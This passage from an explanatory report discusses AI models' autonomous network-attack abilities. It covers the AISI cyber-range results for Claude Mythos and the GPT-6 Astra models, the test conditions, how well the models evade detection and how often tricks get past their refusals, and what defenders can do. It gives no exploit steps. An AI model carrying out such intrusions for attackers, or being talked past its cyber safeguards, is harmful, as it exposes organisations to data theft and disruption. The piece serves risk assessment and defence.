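Tests can at least record how often a model fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in which AISI had deliberately left a way through. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

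AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on a much harder network with no planted way in. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automatic protection on its machines. The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review the design.

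Each model started on an attacker's machine connected to the network but had no login. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median times and costs from AISI's technical report.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
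| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That is a far better record than any model had on the easier network in April. Twelve runs are too few to show that it would always succeed, since a model with a 78 percent success rate would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

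The way the models got in was also new to AISI. They ran experiments to test hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and they built or repaired their own tools. Most of the real attackers had got in by much simpler methods.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a similar network, and a few made it harder.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the model's chances |
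|---|---|
| No security team watching or responding | Better |
| OpenAI's safeguards switched off | Better |
| A router error let the model reach protected internal services from the start | Better |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Better |
| No internet access | Worse |
| No person to guide the model | Worse |
| Small network with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems | Unclear |

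The router error matters most for comparisons of speed. AISI intended the models to break in from outside, but in effect they started with a foothold, so the 15.4 hours leave out much of the work of gaining initial access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI will test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

The test had no defenders, so it also could not measure whether the models would escape notice. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives some indication. GPT-6 Astra solved every network attack task and every task that involved finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 percent of the tasks that involved evading detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 51 percent. Irregular also saw no successful attack against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was hardened too, but evidently not to the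 same degree or in the same way.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better framework, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on them. That is true of what the models can do in such a network, but an attacker might not get the same performance from the public version. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with disallowed cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. In practice the attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can close the account after a few of them.

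The test also does not establish how much faster a model is than a person, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Thesis9 points out that news stories comparing the model's five-hour run with the five months it took to create Zero Energy were comparing the time to pass the test with the time to build it. The cost of a run is more informative. The median was $168, which would pay for about 1.7 hours of a security tester's time at $100 an hour. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs at that price, and could afford to have most of them fail.

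No public account links either Astra model to the attacks described here. The attackers whose models are known mostly used Claude or DeepSeek. The December results are a better guide to attacks in 2027 than to those in 2026.

### How much time defenders have left

Faster attacks matter only if defenders would have responded in time to slower ones. An organisation that takes two weeks to notice an intruder will lose its data whether the theft takes three hours or three days. In Mandiant's data, the median time between an intrusion and its discovery (dwell time) rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got hired as IT workers under false identities.

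In the attack on Taiwan's government, for example, the first alerts went out 19 days after the first recorded wave, so a team of people could have taken two weeks to do what the agents did in four days and still have finished before the alerts.

Organisations with good monitoring have the most to lose from faster attacks. A security team that needs six hours to notice and shut out an intruder would stop a three-day intrusion, but not a three-hour one. Some of the PaperCut victims would have had only five minutes to respond. At that speed, only an automatic response can work, such as software that blocks an account as soon as it detects unusual activity.

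Agents make attacks easier to detect in one respect. The NCSC found that the agent frameworks attackers now use are "noisy" because they search exhaustively and try many things that fail. This fits Irregular's low score for evasion. The NCSC warned that future frameworks may put more effort into stealth, and an operator could already slow an agent down to make it harder to detect.

Patching is a harder problem, because AI also finds flaws faster than people can fix them. The Taiwanese ministry's June report cites a forecast of about 66,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026. Attackers are exploiting or likely to exploit only about 7 percent of them, a share that has not risen. Because the total is growing, that share still means more dangerous flaws, about 4,600 by this forecast, though the ministry finds the steady share somewhat reassuring. Part of the growth comes only from better record-keeping,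 because some of the organisations that assign catalogue numbers have become much more active.

Patching is not keeping up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software, had disclosed 530 critical ones by May 2026, of which 75 had a patch. Each patch took about two weeks to develop. Customers then have to install the patches, and the median organisation in Verizon's 2026 study of breaches faced roughly 50 percent more critical flaws, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported. Exposing fewer systems is more realistic for a small organisation, because a system that outsiders can't reach does not need a patch within hours.

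### The best case for a large change, and for a modest one

One argument for expecting a large change is the rate of improvement. In about eight months, models went from completing an easy network in three of ten attempts to completing a hard one every time, and the median cost fell by 61 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attackers have so far used weaker models, often with clumsy frameworks, and a few of them still broke into hundreds of organisations. Open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, so safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic will not keep such abilities from attackers for long.

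Victims' defences are also unlikely to improve as quickly. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that optimistic accounts of AI in defence describe a few well-equipped companies. Most organisations are "trailing-edge" ones that depend on old software and have too few security staff. They have been safe partly because nobody had the time to attack them all, and cheap agents would remove that protection.

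Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will benefit more than defenders, at least in the short term. He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can run an agent without restrictions and accept that it will break things, but a hospital that lets an agent disconnect machines has to decide who is responsible when it disconnects the wrong one.

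Agents may have changed the speed and scale of attacks only modestly. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses behind the recent rise are new, and that good ordinary practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. People could already exploit these weaknesses quickly, and victims were already slow to notice. Agents also don't shorten some of the work that limits criminals' income, such as negotiating ransoms and laundering the money. That would explain how scanning can grow so much faster than successful intrusions.

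Defenders can use the same models, often before attackers get them. The British government started Project DROMOS as a four-week trial of AI on its own networks, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders because they own their networks, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. An attacker's agent has to work out from outside how the network is set up and what counts as normal, without raising an alarm.

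The two views differ mainly in how quickly they expect organisations to act on what they already know. DROMOS found critical flaws in government systems that anyone could have exploited, and finding them was probably easier than getting them fixed. The modest view better fits the record up to the summer of 2026, since the agents mostly sped up attacks that would have worked anyway and the national counts had barely moved. The NCSC's report of a marked rise since September is the first good evidence that this may be changing.
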